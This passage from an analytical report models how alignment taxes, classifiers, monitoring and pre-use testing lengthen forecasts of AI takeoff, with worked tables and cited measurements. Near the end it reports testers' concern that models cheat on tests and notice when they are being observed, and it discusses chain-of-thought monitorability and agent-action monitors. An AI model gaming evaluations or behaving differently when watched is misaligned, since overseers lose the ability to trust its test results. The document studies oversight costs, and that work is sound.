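In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, split the tax into three parts that affect a takeoff model differently. One is the performance tax, which is the ability a model loses compared with an unaligned model. Leike suggests measuring it by the extra computing needed to make up the loss when the model runs. If an aligned model must attempt every task twice and keep the better answer to match the unaligned one, the tax is 100 percent.

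A performance tax on AI researchers increases the compute needed for research. If running these AIs takes a quarter of research compute and aligned ones need twice as much compute for the same work, each piece of research takes 25 percent more compute. This is equivalent to losing a fifth of the research compute. Running the model longer can't make up for some losses of ability, and those losses directly lower research productivity, φ.

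Development taxes are the money, compute and staff time that go into aligning a model. Leike's rough guess was that developing InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was based on. The compute part of this tax lowers the research share, x, if it is taken from capability research. But Leike adds that most of the cost did not depend on model size, and a fixed amount of compute becomes a smaller share as the total grows. A safety programme that uses a fifth of research compute at AC and never expands uses about 2.5 percent of research compute 18 months later. It lengthens the reference takeoff by 0.4 months, compared with 1.3 months if it always uses a fifth.

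The time-to-deployment tax is the time needed to turn a newly trained model into a sufficiently aligned one. Leike reports that this took about nine months for GPT-3, and that OpenAI had cut it to three months by the time he wrote by reusing data and code. He expected the existing methods to fail once models did work that people struggle to evaluate, so the time could rise again. This tax belongs in the delay equation as an internal-use lag only if researchers wait for the aligned version.

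*Three kinds of competitiveness*, published by the research group AI Impacts, makes a similar division, rating safety proposals on performance, cost and date. It judges that training advanced AIs to have human values would do very well on performance and fairly well on cost, but would probably take longer to get working than other proposals. A forecaster who measured only performance would miss most of such a method's effect on takeoff.

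### A constant tax

The simplest case is a tax that slows research by the same factor throughout takeoff. If a developer cuts its research share from x₀ to x, research becomes slower by the factor

M = (x₀/x)^e

where e is the returns exponent, 0.5 in the reference equation. A tax on speed itself can go straight into M, so a 10 percent slowdown makes M 1/0.9, or 1.11.

To get from AC to TED-AI, the developer must accumulate a fixed amount of research capacity, counting each month's capacity as (xK)^e. Since compute is growing, the amount accumulated by month t is proportional to exp(gt) − 1, where g is the growth rate of research capacity. The reference value of g is 0.058 a month, which doubles capacity every 12 months. A taxed developer has accumulated only 1/M as much by any given date. It therefore reaches TED-AI when exp(gt) − 1 is M times as large as it was at the end of the full-speed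 takeoff. Solving for t gives the new duration:

(1/g) × ln[1 + M × (exp(gT) − 1)]

T is the full-speed duration. For T = 18 months:

| Change in compute for capability research | M | Takeoff duration | Duration if compute did not grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 18.0 months | 18.0 months |
| A fifth less | 1.12 | 19.3 months | 20.1 months |
| Half as much | 1.41 | 22.1 months | 25.5 months |
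| Share cut from 50 to 7.7 percent | 2.55 | 30.0 months | 45.9 months |

The last column assumes that research is productive enough for a full-speed takeoff to last 18 months without compute growth. In that case, the tax multiplies the duration by M. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives the same comparison for a halved research share, which delays TED-AI by 4.1 months with growing compute and by 7.5 months without. The cut to 7.7 percent also comes from Gan, who chose it because it causes exactly the one-year delay he allows before a rival might catch up.

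Two things limit how much the tax delays the developer. Research compute has diminishing returns, so halving it reduces research speed by only 29 percent. Compute also grows over time, so a developer that falls behind reaches each later stage with more chips than it would have had at full speed. If its research compute is halved, the developer always has as much as a full-speed developer had six months earlier, so its delay approaches six months in a very long takeoff but never exceeds it. Likewise, losing a fifth of research compute can't delay the developer by more than 1.9 months, the time in which total compute grows by a quarter.

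The strength of research feedback does not appear in the formula. Slower research delays the arrival of better AI researchers, but this is equally true of the full-speed path, and the effect cancels once T is fixed. For a given g, a constant tax therefore lengthens an 18-month takeoff by the same amount whether feedback or compute growth is the main reason it is that short.

The returns exponent matters more. Halving the research share would lengthen an 18-month full-speed takeoff to 23.4 months if the exponent were 1, meaning research speed rose in proportion to compute, and to 20.9 months if it were 0.3. The range is narrower than the difference in exponents suggests, because research that slows more when it loses compute also speeds up more as compute grows.

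Small cuts to capability research compute delay TED-AI only slightly. If capability research starts with 50 percent of total compute, moving one percentage point elsewhere causes a delay of 0.11 months, a little over three days. If it starts with 65 percent, the delay is 0.09 months, because a point is then a smaller fraction of research compute. The 65 percent share may be closer to reality for at least one company. Gan notes that, according to Anthropic's stock-market filing, paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The rest covers safety work, free users and other internal uses as well as capability research, so the filing does not give a research share.

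In this model, taking compute from customers for safety work does not lengthen takeoff. In one of Gan's examples, the developer raises its safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent using only compute taken from customers, and it reaches every capability level on the original date. Customers lose services, so there is still an alignment tax in Christiano's sense. Gan assumes that the developer has already committed to buying its compute, but over a longer period, lost revenue could slow the growth of compute.

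A constant tax causes most of its delay early. With half the research compute, the developer is already 3.1 months late in reaching a capability of 0.25, but loses only one more month by TED-AI. The AI Futures Project considers this a serious weakness of fixed compute shares. It would prefer to have the extra time late in takeoff, when going too fast is riskier and the AI systems can help more with alignment.

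### A tax that rises with capability

The alignment tax will probably change as AI improves. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) treats the ratio of necessary safety spending to capability spending as a function of how powerful a technology is. Some safety problems have a solution that engineers can keep applying cheaply, such as fire-resistant materials in buildings. Others, such as computer security, need continuing work because each advance creates new weaknesses. Cotton-Barratt expects most dangerous technologies to involve both kinds of problem, with a tax that peaks while people are still learning how to make the technology safe and then settles at a lower level.

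The safety tax, the ratio of compute spent on safety to compute spent on capabilities, determines how much of a fixed research budget goes to capabilities. The reference developer spends 5 percent of its compute on safety and 50 percent on capabilities, a safety tax of 10 percent. If it had to split the same 55 percent equally, takeoff would last 21.5 months. If it had to spend ten times as much on safety as on capabilities, takeoff would last 33 months.

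In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) argues that the necessary alignment tax peaks at mild to moderate superintelligence. He thinks systems about as capable as people have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe, because they would struggle to build an independent power base or to stay hidden inside a company that was looking for them. By the time of strong superintelligence, earlier systems will probably have worked out much of the theory of alignment. In between, AI may automate capability research well before safety research, since progress in capabilities is easier to measure. He acknowledges that uneven automation could also favour safety, and he is not very confident overall. If he is right, the necessary tax rises for most or all of the way from AC to TED-AI, and a forecast that continues to superintelligence must also include the peak.

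Leike describes another way for the tax to grow, in which each generation of AI does the alignment work for the next. If this work would cost 1 percent as much as developing the new system without any tax, even a 1,000 percent performance tax on the AI doing it would raise the total to only 11 percent of the development cost. If the developer lost 11 percent of its capability-research compute as a result, takeoff would lengthen by about 0.7 months. The cost could grow much larger if each generation carried a heavier performance tax than the last. For example, seven successive 10 percent reductions in research speed would leave it at 48 percent of its untaxed level.

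The shape of the tax matters as much as its size. In the rising and falling cases below, the tax changes by an equal proportion with each step along the capability scale:

| Tax on research speed | Takeoff duration | Time spent in the upper half of the capability scale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 months | 2.9 months |
| Rises from nothing at AC to half at TED-AI | 20.8 months | 4.2 months |
| Falls from half at AC to nothing at TED-AI | 23.9 months | 2.5 months |
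| Half throughout | 26.6 months | 3.6 months |
| Rises enough to cancel the gains from better AI researchers | 30.1 months | 9.2 months |

The rising tax adds only 2.8 months because it is low while progress is slow and rises as progress speeds up. It delays the developer by less than a month over the slow first quarter of the capability scale. By the time the tax cuts research to close to half speed, the developer has little of the scale left to cover.

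The rising tax gives people more time with the stronger systems than a constant tax of one half, 4.2 months against 3.6. Under the constant tax, the developer reaches the midpoint at month 23 instead of month 16.6. It has more than twice as much compute at that point as it would under the rising tax, so it covers the upper half faster despite the heavier tax. A falling tax leaves slightly less time in the upper half than no tax at all. A longer takeoff therefore doesn't always give people more time to study highly capable AI.

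In the last row, research productivity never rises above its AC level. This could happen if people had to check all the AI researchers' work and could not check faster as the AI improved. By TED-AI, the tax removes 90 percent of research speed, but growing compute still completes the takeoff in about 30 months, the same time it would take without research feedback.

### Safety work that improves capabilities

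Some safety work makes AI more useful, so the tax could be negative. LessWrong's *Alignment tax* entry gives no tax as the best case, but *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) disputes this. Leike had already noted that alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores, and that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to models of similar size without that training.

Such a gain does not necessarily shorten a forecast takeoff. Leike compared aligned models with raw ones trained only to continue text, while the trends behind today's forecasts already include alignment training. A developer going as fast as it can would also already do any safety work it knew would speed up its research. The tax on further safety work is therefore zero or positive, unless the developer has overlooked something useful.

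Safety research can still recover part of its own cost. Gan represents this spillover by replacing the research share x with

x + χs

where s is the safety share and χ is the fraction of safety compute that works as if the developer had spent it on capabilities. He tries a value of 0.2. The AI Futures Project's example of compute minimums implies the same figure. Customers get 70 percent of compute, safety 25 percent and capabilities 5 percent, and the group assumes that the safety research produces as much capability progress as an extra 5 percent allocation would.

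Under the reference equation, spillovers greatly weaken this rule:

| Spillover χ | Takeoff duration under the 70/25/5 split |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.1 months |
| 0.2 | 28.3 months |
| 0.5 | 24.7 months |
| 1 | 21.6 months |

Each row assumes that the spillover also existed before the rule and that the full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months. A spillover of 0.2 removes about a third of the delay, because so little direct capability research is left that the contribution from safety work doubles it. For a milder shift, which raises the safety share from 5 to 25 percent and cuts capability research from 50 to 30 percent, the same spillover shortens takeoff only from 21.0 to 20.2 months.

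A tax can be negative in this equation if the extra safety compute comes from customers. Raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent this way, with a spillover of 0.2, shortens takeoff to 17.6 months. If the compute comes from capability research, the tax is negative only when χ is greater than 1, which would mean safety research advanced capabilities faster than capability research did.

Spillovers also make some pauses incomplete. Suppose a developer stops all capability research and moves the compute to safety, so that safety gets 55 percent of the total. With a spillover of 0.2, capabilities keep advancing at 46 percent of their previous speed.

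The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, which a regulator would struggle to separate. It therefore proposes that companies publish the results of their required safety research and most of the code. A company that used its safety compute for capabilities would then be using its own resources to produce advances that its competitors could share. The group suggests starting with a safety minimum of about 5 percent of compute, low enough to be acceptable even if all of it effectively went to capabilities, and raising the minimum once the arrangement works.

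Gan's results suggest that measuring spillovers would be worth the effort. He imagines a regulator that must fix compute shares before knowing how safety research works, and compares its choice with the best one given that knowledge. Without spillovers, the regulator's ignorance adds at most 0.15 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe in his main case, but with spillovers it can add 5.9 points if customers can use all the compute that becomes free after takeoff. The regulator sets the safety share too low because it does not know that safety work will make up some of the lost time.

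## What safety measures cost in practice

The examples of alignment taxes so far used invented numbers. Since 2025, companies and academics have measured some real alignment taxes, but in different units: benchmark points, extra computing each time a model answers, and shares of a company's chips or staff. To be used in a takeoff forecast, these measurements must all be converted into changes in research speed, and some can't be yet.

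### Ability lost in safety training

Safety training can badly damage reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, trained an open reasoning model, s1.1-32B, to refuse harmful requests by taking it through 1,000 example refusals five times. In one set of examples a short, fixed piece of reasoning came before each refusal. In the other, called SafeChain, the reasoning was long. They then tested the model on three mathematics and science benchmarks and on 1,000 harmful questions:

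| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning model after short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Reasoning model after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals made the model much safer but lowered its score by 31 points, more than it had gained from reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the score by 7 points, and the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions. Results also varied between models. With SafeChain, a model derived from DeepSeek-R1 lost only 1 point on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, perhaps because SafeChain's examples came from a related DeepSeek model. A third model lost 8 points on that test and became no safer.

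These losses come from a crude procedure that adds safety training as a separate last step. DeepSeek describes a final stage for R1 that works on safety and reasoning together. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several other attempts to avoid the loss, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) rewards the model for answers that a program can check, and counts a tax only if reasoning falls below its original level, so a good enough method would have no tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier methods had reduced the loss but not eliminated it.

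The training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight GPUs, so the alignment tax here is almost entirely lost benchmark performance. There is no established way to convert that loss into research speed. A model that scores 7 points lower might be nearly as good at running experiments, or it might fail at the hardest steps and delay the rest of the work. More computing time might also recover some of the lost performance, and the extra computing time would then be the better measure of the tax.

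### Screening for misuse

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are AI models that screen conversations for dangerous material, such as help with making chemical or biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that they add 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run a model. The estimate applies a price per word fragment to a random sample of real queries. The classifiers also raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

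A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system that needs much less computation. The first improvement, a larger classifier that reads each answer together with the question, increased computation by half. Using a quick first check and sending only suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier saved far more. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the protected model has already produced while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. During a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of conversations to the stronger classifier.

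The final system needs 3.5 percent as much computing as the old one, which implies that the overhead fell from 23.7 percent to about 0.8 percent, close to Anthropic's figure of roughly 1 percent. It would have refused 0.05 percent of queries in the trial. It also protected better against attacks. People paid to attack it found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system. A forecast that projected the 2025 overhead forward would have overestimated this tax more than twentyfold.

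### Keeping reasoning readable

A chain of thought lets a human or another AI check why a model did something. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses the term "monitorability tax" for what developers give up to keep this check useful. They would accept this tax by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can be almost as capable, and more of its thinking appears in text that a monitor can read.

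*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, scores how well a monitor can predict a property of a model's behaviour, such as cheating on a coding task. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it correctly clears. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold, gave them all the same further training, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. Switching to a smaller model of similar capability could often raise the score substantially, but this took more inference compute and slightly reduced capability.

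OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" for both the extra compute and the lost capability, so a forecaster has to check which one a number refers to. The extra compute depends on which two models are compared. OpenAI did not consider how long the smaller model takes to finish, which could matter a lot in research if each experiment has to wait for the previous answer. It also trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

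Making a model easier to monitor does not always make it much less capable. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and inconsistent link between how capable small models were and how easy they were to monitor. But one model with 1.5 billion parameters became very easy to monitor after it was trained to follow instructions, and it also lost a substantial amount of performance.

### Compute and staff spent on safety

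In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies disclose how they divide their compute, how much of their AI research is done by AI, and how well they oversee their agents. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The company cautioned that this share understates its safety effort because safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A single week may also be unrepresentative, since one large training run could lower the safety share.

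In the reference takeoff, 5 percent of all compute goes to safety and 50 percent to capability research. Safety therefore gets about 9 percent of research compute, 1.5 times Anthropic's figure.

Companies' safety pledges are a poor guide to their spending on safety. Gan notes that OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, over four years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold from 2023 to 2025, so 20 percent of the 2023 capacity would be about 1 percent of the 2025 capacity. The share would be higher if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

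Staff figures are even rougher. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) described investment in safety roles as looking like a rounding error beside spending on capabilities. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives Olson's count as about 373 full-time safety workers among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. Mentat points out that the count has no clear definition of safety work. The total includes all employees, so the safety share of research staff is probably higher.

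Publications are weak evidence of how much of their resources AI companies devote to safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) used an AI model to classify 378 blog posts and papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by title. Safety's share of Anthropic's publications fell over time, but the sample missed posts on the company's separate alignment blog. Commenters also objected that companies publish little of their work on making frontier models more capable, so safety's share of publications could look high even if it got few resources.

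### From an overhead to research speed

Converting a safety measure's overhead into an effect on research speed requires an assumption about who bears it. The original classifiers are a good example because their overhead was large. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $2.7 billion for inference compute and $4.1 billion for research compute.

1. If $2.7 billion is the inference bill without classifiers, an overhead of 23.7 percent adds $0.64 billion.
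2. If Anthropic takes all of that from research, it loses 15.6 percent of its research compute and keeps 84.4 percent.
3. With a returns exponent of 0.5, research speed falls to √0.844, or 91.9 percent of its earlier level. Research is 8.1 percent slower.
4. By the constant-tax formula, an 18-month takeoff then lasts 19.0 months.

The second step matters most, since research doesn't slow if customers pay for the overhead. If the compute comes out of research instead, the slowdown depends on how much inference the company runs. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and inference. With that split, the same overhead would slow research by 12.7 percent.

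The exponent matters less. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With 0.45 as the exponent on compute, the classifiers slow research by 7.4 percent instead of 8.1. The labour exponent also gives a rough conversion for staff:

| Cost | Reported size | Slowdown if capability research pays |
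|---|---|---|
| Original classifiers | 23.7% of inference compute | 8.1% |
| Newer classifiers | about 1% of inference compute | 0.3% |
| Safety research at Anthropic | 6% of research compute | 3.0% |
| Safety staff at four companies | 3.4% of employees | 1.9% |

The staff figure assumes that safety workers would otherwise speed up capability research as much as the average employee does. The last two rows also compare today's companies with hypothetical ones that do no safety work, which is the wrong comparison for most forecasts.

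### Costs already in the trend

Past progress already reflects some spending on safety, so a forecaster should subtract only the increase. For safety research, the correct factor on research speed is:

[(1 − s₁) / (1 − s₀)]^e

Here s₀ is safety's share of research compute during the period the trend is based on, s₁ is its later share, and e is the returns exponent. If the two shares are equal, the factor is 1 and the forecast doesn't change, however large the shares are.

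Suppose a company raises safety from 6 to 20 percent of its research compute. Research slows by 7.7 percent, and an 18-month takeoff lengthens by 0.9 months. A forecaster who ignored the original 6 percent would calculate a slowdown of 10.6 percent and a delay of 1.3 months, both about 40 percent too high. The starting share is uncertain. If it averaged 3 percent over the trend period, the slowdown would be 9.2 percent.

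The same reasoning applies to losses that nobody has converted into a delay, such as reduced ability from safety training. Guan and colleagues report that OpenAI avoids directly rewarding or penalising a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning, so that the reasoning stays informative. OpenAI's past progress already reflects any loss from this policy, so continuing it adds no new alignment tax.

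A falling tax causes a different error, which is to treat a one-time gain as a trend. If Anthropic had taken all the compute for its classifiers from research, the more efficient version would have sped up research by about 8 percent. Almost no overhead remains to remove, so extrapolating from progress over that year would wrongly assume similar savings in later years.

A forecast of the fastest technically possible progress should remove the existing alignment tax. But moving Anthropic's 6 percent to capability research would shorten an 18-month takeoff by only about ten days, assuming the safety work doesn't itself help capabilities. That difference is negligible compared with the other uncertainties.

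### Safety inside automated research

Safety overhead on AI systems that do research is the most likely to grow. Even if the overhead per system stays the same, its effect increases as these systems use more of the research compute. In the July week that Anthropic measured, AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent of the company's research compute. Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

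Suppose safer AI researchers need twice as much compute for the same work, perhaps because they are smaller models that reason for longer. If running AI researchers takes 12 percent of research compute, this slows research by 5.5 percent. If it takes 50 percent, the slowdown is 18 percent. These slowdowns are relative to current practice, so a forecast based on past trends should include them.

The monitorability tax per AI researcher could also rise. OpenAI warns that larger models may do more of their thinking without writing it down, and a developer might then have to give up more capability to keep the reasoning readable. In two large reinforcement learning runs, OpenAI saw no lasting decline in monitorability, but it did not rule one out for larger runs.

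Anthropic has published some figures on how often its monitoring interrupts agents. One system, which checks actions before they run, blocked about 0.002 percent of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026, or one in 47,000, according to IT之家. Even if each blocked action wasted as much work as 100 ordinary ones, the agents would lose about 0.2 percent of their work. A second system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. People review roughly the 50 most urgent, which a small team could handle. These counts leave out the compute the monitors use and the time agents spend waiting for approval.

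Human review could take much more time if AI systems choose the experiments and interpret the results. Reviewing fifty transcripts a week may be enough while people still direct most of the research, but reviewers may later need to check whether whole lines of research are sound, which takes far longer than deciding whether one action was dangerous. The savings from classifiers may not carry over to this work either, since recognising instructions for a weapon is a narrower task than recognising a subtly misleading experiment.

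None of the published figures measures how much safety measures slow a research team made up mostly of AIs. An experiment could give the same research projects to agents with and without the proposed safeguards, then compare the compute used, the time taken and the quality of the results. The projects would have to run long enough for reviewers to discover some mistakes late, because repeating weeks of work could take more time and compute than all the routine monitoring.

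## Whether proportional costs or fixed delays lengthen takeoff more

Some safety measures slow research by a percentage, while others delay it by a fixed number of days or months. People often argue that percentage slowdowns lengthen takeoff more, because they slow every improvement, including those that would have sped up later research, whereas a fixed delay ends. This argument mostly holds for a one-time delay, but it can fail when the delay comes from a test that every new model must pass before researchers may use it.

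### A single delay under steady growth

Suppose some measure of capability, such as effective compute, doubles every D months. A developer that once lost d months has this fraction of full-speed capability at every later date:

2^(−d/D)

If a tax instead slows progress by a fraction τ, then after t months the developer has this fraction:

2^(−τt/D)

Only the second expression contains t, so only the tax costs the developer a growing share of its capability. For a doubling time of 6 months, the two compare as follows:

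| Months since the start | After one 3-month delay | With a 10 percent tax |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 71% | 87% |
| 30 | 71% | 71% |
| 60 | 71% | 50% |

A proportional tax of τ adds more time than a one-off delay of d months only after d/τ months, which is 30 months for a 10% tax and a three-month delay. Many forecast takeoffs are shorter than that. With steady growth, an 18-month takeoff would last 21 months with the delay and 20 with the tax. A one-off delay can therefore lengthen a short takeoff more than a small tax would.

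Under the reference equation, a delay that affects only public release does not lengthen takeoff, so any tax on research lengthens it more.

These calculations assume that progress resumes at its old rate after the delay. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts this with a model in which the developer catches up to where it would have been without the delay, and guesses that the truth is somewhere in between. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, also expects a partial catch-up, because chips and algorithms keep improving while developers wait. Progress is unusually fast during the catch-up. If the catch-up happens at the capability levels where preparation is most useful, an early pause leaves people less time at those levels than no pause would. felipecalerof argues that a slowdown gains time at those levels only if it lasts until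 AI has passed through them.

The reference equation gives the same result. At full speed, the developer spends 2.9 months in the upper half of the capability scale. A year-long stop just after AC would delay TED-AI by 5.2 months but shorten that period to 2.1 months, because the developer would have much more compute afterward. Halving its research compute throughout would delay TED-AI by less, 4.1 months, but lengthen the period to 3.3 months.

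### A delay in every generation

A simple calculation can compare a tax with a delay that recurs with every AI model. Suppose a takeoff consists of six generations, where a generation is the time researchers need to build the next model. The first generation lasts 6 months, and each later one takes 1/k as long as the one before. If k is 1, better AI does not speed up research, while if k is 2, each new model doubles the speed of research.

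The tax in this example makes every generation 25 percent longer. The alternative is a one-month test before researchers may use each new model. The model that begins the takeoff needs a test too, so the developer goes through six tests before it finishes the sixth new model. Research could stop during the tests, or it could continue with the previous model:

| k | No safety cost | 25 percent tax | Tests, research stops | Tests, research continues |
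|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0 months | 45.0 months | 42.0 months | 36.0 months |
| 1.5 | 16.4 months | 20.5 months | 22.4 months | 18.4 months |
| 2 | 11.8 months | 14.8 months | 17.8 months | 14.5 months |
| 3 | 9.0 months | 11.2 months | 15.0 months | 12.0 months |

The tax lengthens takeoff by 25 percent in every row. If research stops during the tests, they always add six months, which is 17 percent of the takeoff when k is 1 and 51 percent when k is 2. The tests add more time than the tax once k reaches about 1.2, because the average generation is then shorter than four months and a one-month test adds more than a quarter to it.

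Tests lengthen takeoff much less if researchers can keep working with the previous model. When k is 1, they don't lengthen it at all, since the new model would not have made research any faster. When k is 2, they lengthen it by 23 percent, slightly less than the tax does. They add more time than the tax only when feedback is somewhat stronger, and when k is 3 they lengthen takeoff by about a third.

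Stopping all research is the harsher assumption, and it does not match the proposed rules for internal use, which leave older models available. The assumption would be realistic if the test needed most of the company's compute or its best researchers, or if a worrying result made the company distrust the previous model too.

The reference takeoff falls between these cases. Six equal steps along its capability scale take 8.6, 4.1, 2.3, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.6 months. Each step is 1.5 to 2.1 times as long as the next, which corresponds to a k of about 1.7. At that value, one-month tests lengthen takeoff more than a 25 percent tax if research stops during them, and less if it continues.

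A longer wait can lengthen takeoff more than the tax does, even if research continues. In the delay equation, a three-month internal-use lag adds about 3.5 months to the 18-month takeoff, while a tax that makes each piece of research take 25 percent longer adds 2.6 months. Both results are for research that is ten times as productive at TED-AI as at AC. If it were only three times as productive and the full-speed takeoff still lasted 18 months, the lag would add about 1.9 months and the tax would still add 2.6.

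A proportional cost lengthens takeoff more than a one-off delay does if takeoff lasts long enough, and it always lengthens takeoff more than a delay that affects only public release. But a delay repeated inside the research loop lengthens takeoff more than a proportional cost does once feedback is strong enough. The strength required depends on how long the delay is and how much research continues during it.

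A proportional tax and a fixed delay also add time at different points in takeoff. With k at 2, the last three generations take 1.3 months at full speed, 1.6 with the tax, and 2.5 with the tests if research continues, even though the whole takeoff is slightly shorter with those tests than with the tax. The AI Futures Project found a similar pattern when it simulated its own proposals. Compared with fixed compute shares, which act like a tax, its nine-month rule gave faster progress at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. The group prefers to gain time late in takeoff, so by its standards a repeated delay can be better than a tax even when both add the same number of months.

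If the generations continued indefinitely with k at 2, the full-speed developer would complete infinitely many of them in 12 months. A 25 percent tax would only extend that to 15 months, but a one-month test before each new model would make it impossible in any finite time, as an internal-use lag does in the delay equation. Fixed delays therefore matter most in the fastest forecasts.

### Whether testing gets faster too

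All of this assumes that a test takes as long at the end of takeoff as at the beginning, but AI could speed up testing as well as research. If the one-month test shortens in proportion to the time needed to build each model, it always adds a sixth to that time. The fixed delay is then a proportional cost of 17 percent, and the takeoff with k at 2 lasts 13.8 months, a month less than with the tax.

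This reply works only if nearly the whole test gets faster. A forecaster can split the testing time for each generation into two parts:

testing time = a + bL

L is the time needed to build the model, b is the testing time that shrinks as research speeds up, and a is the testing time that stays fixed. If one week of the original month of testing is fixed, k is 2 and research stops during tests, takeoff lasts 14.8 months, the same as with the 25 percent tax. By the last generation, the developer builds a model in less than six days and then spends more than a week testing it.

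Some tests should take much less time. Testers with enough compute can run thousands of short, separate tasks at once, and AI can write the tasks and grade the answers. The AI Futures Project suggests that AI systems might also do some of the auditing that checks whether a company is following the rules, and notes that the company can shut down an AI auditor and wipe its memory afterwards. This could save time that companies and human auditors would otherwise spend negotiating access to trade secrets.

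In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some outside testers say they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They have not become faster, and they often share a single connection to the model with a usage limit, so they can't make up for the lost time by running more tests at once. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributes such problems to companies giving access voluntarily, which means that testers have to stay on good terms with them. A forecaster who extrapolated from this drop in testing time would be projecting the least testing that companies will accept, not how quickly it can be done properly.

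The tests are also getting bigger. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the compute an agent needs for a task grows in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, though it has checked this only for cybersecurity and software engineering. If this holds more widely, testing a model on month-long projects takes about 20 times as much compute as testing it on the same number of day-long ones, since a month has about 20 working days. More chips let testers run more projects at once, but they do not necessarily speed up a single project, because many of its steps depend on earlier results.

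Long trials are therefore the hardest to shorten. A lecturer on Stanford's machine-learning course CS224R (2026) concluded that the only sure way to learn how a model behaves after a month is to run it for a month. The Information reported a similar concern from the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who told a conference panel that models would soon be able to work for weeks or indefinitely. Evaluating a model could then take longer than training it, which might slow the development of new models.

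Part of such a trial could still get shorter. If a model runs ten times as fast on better chips, it can do a month of purely digital work in three days, but it can't speed up laboratory experiments or replies from human colleagues. A trial on software might take less than half as long, while one on drug discovery would keep most of its length because the model has to wait for experiments. AI research is closer to software, but its experiments include training runs, which also take time.

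Testing time could even rise if models take on longer tasks with each generation. Suppose the first test takes a month and each later test takes 25 percent longer than the one before. With k at 2, the six tests take 11.3 months in total. If research stops during tests, takeoff lasts 23.1 months, almost twice as long as at full speed.

Human review is hard to speed up for a different reason. More reviewers can read more transcripts, but a person who has to understand a long line of research before approving it can't work much faster just because an AI produced the research faster. AI summaries would help if reviewers could trust them. But Chan told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and notice when they are being tested, so testers have to work out how a model would behave if it thought nobody was watching. An AI reviewer could have the same faults as the model it reviews, so a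 company that uses one to save time may still want people to check a sample of its judgments.

Short tests can also miss the behaviour that matters most, as Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview did. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic was worried about long runs on networked systems and acknowledged that these were hard to test in advance. A company could respond with a longer trial before internal use, which adds to the lag, or by giving staff the model in stages and watching it closely. The second approach causes less delay, since some researchers benefit from the model during the trial, but it exposes the company to the model before the results are in.

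Developers could also test models during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that external deployment is no longer the important threshold, because a capable misaligned model could cause harm earlier, during training or internal tests. These tests would add little time to takeoff unless they found a problem. The finished model may behave differently from the versions tested, so developers would still need to do some testing after training.

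## Pauses triggered by evaluations, written as simulation rules

A government could order developers to stop capability research for a year, starting on a date fixed in advance. A forecaster needs only the start date and length to add such a pause to the reference equation. The start and length of a triggered pause depend on the AI's capability and the state of the safeguards, so the simulation has to calculate them.

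The difference between a scheduled pause and a triggered one matters most if takeoff is faster than expected. A pause scheduled for month 15 begins about halfway up the capability scale if the full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months. If the takeoff lasts only 12 months, the developer reaches TED-AI three months before the pause is due. A pause triggered at a capability of 0.5 starts at the same level in both cases.

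### The algorithm

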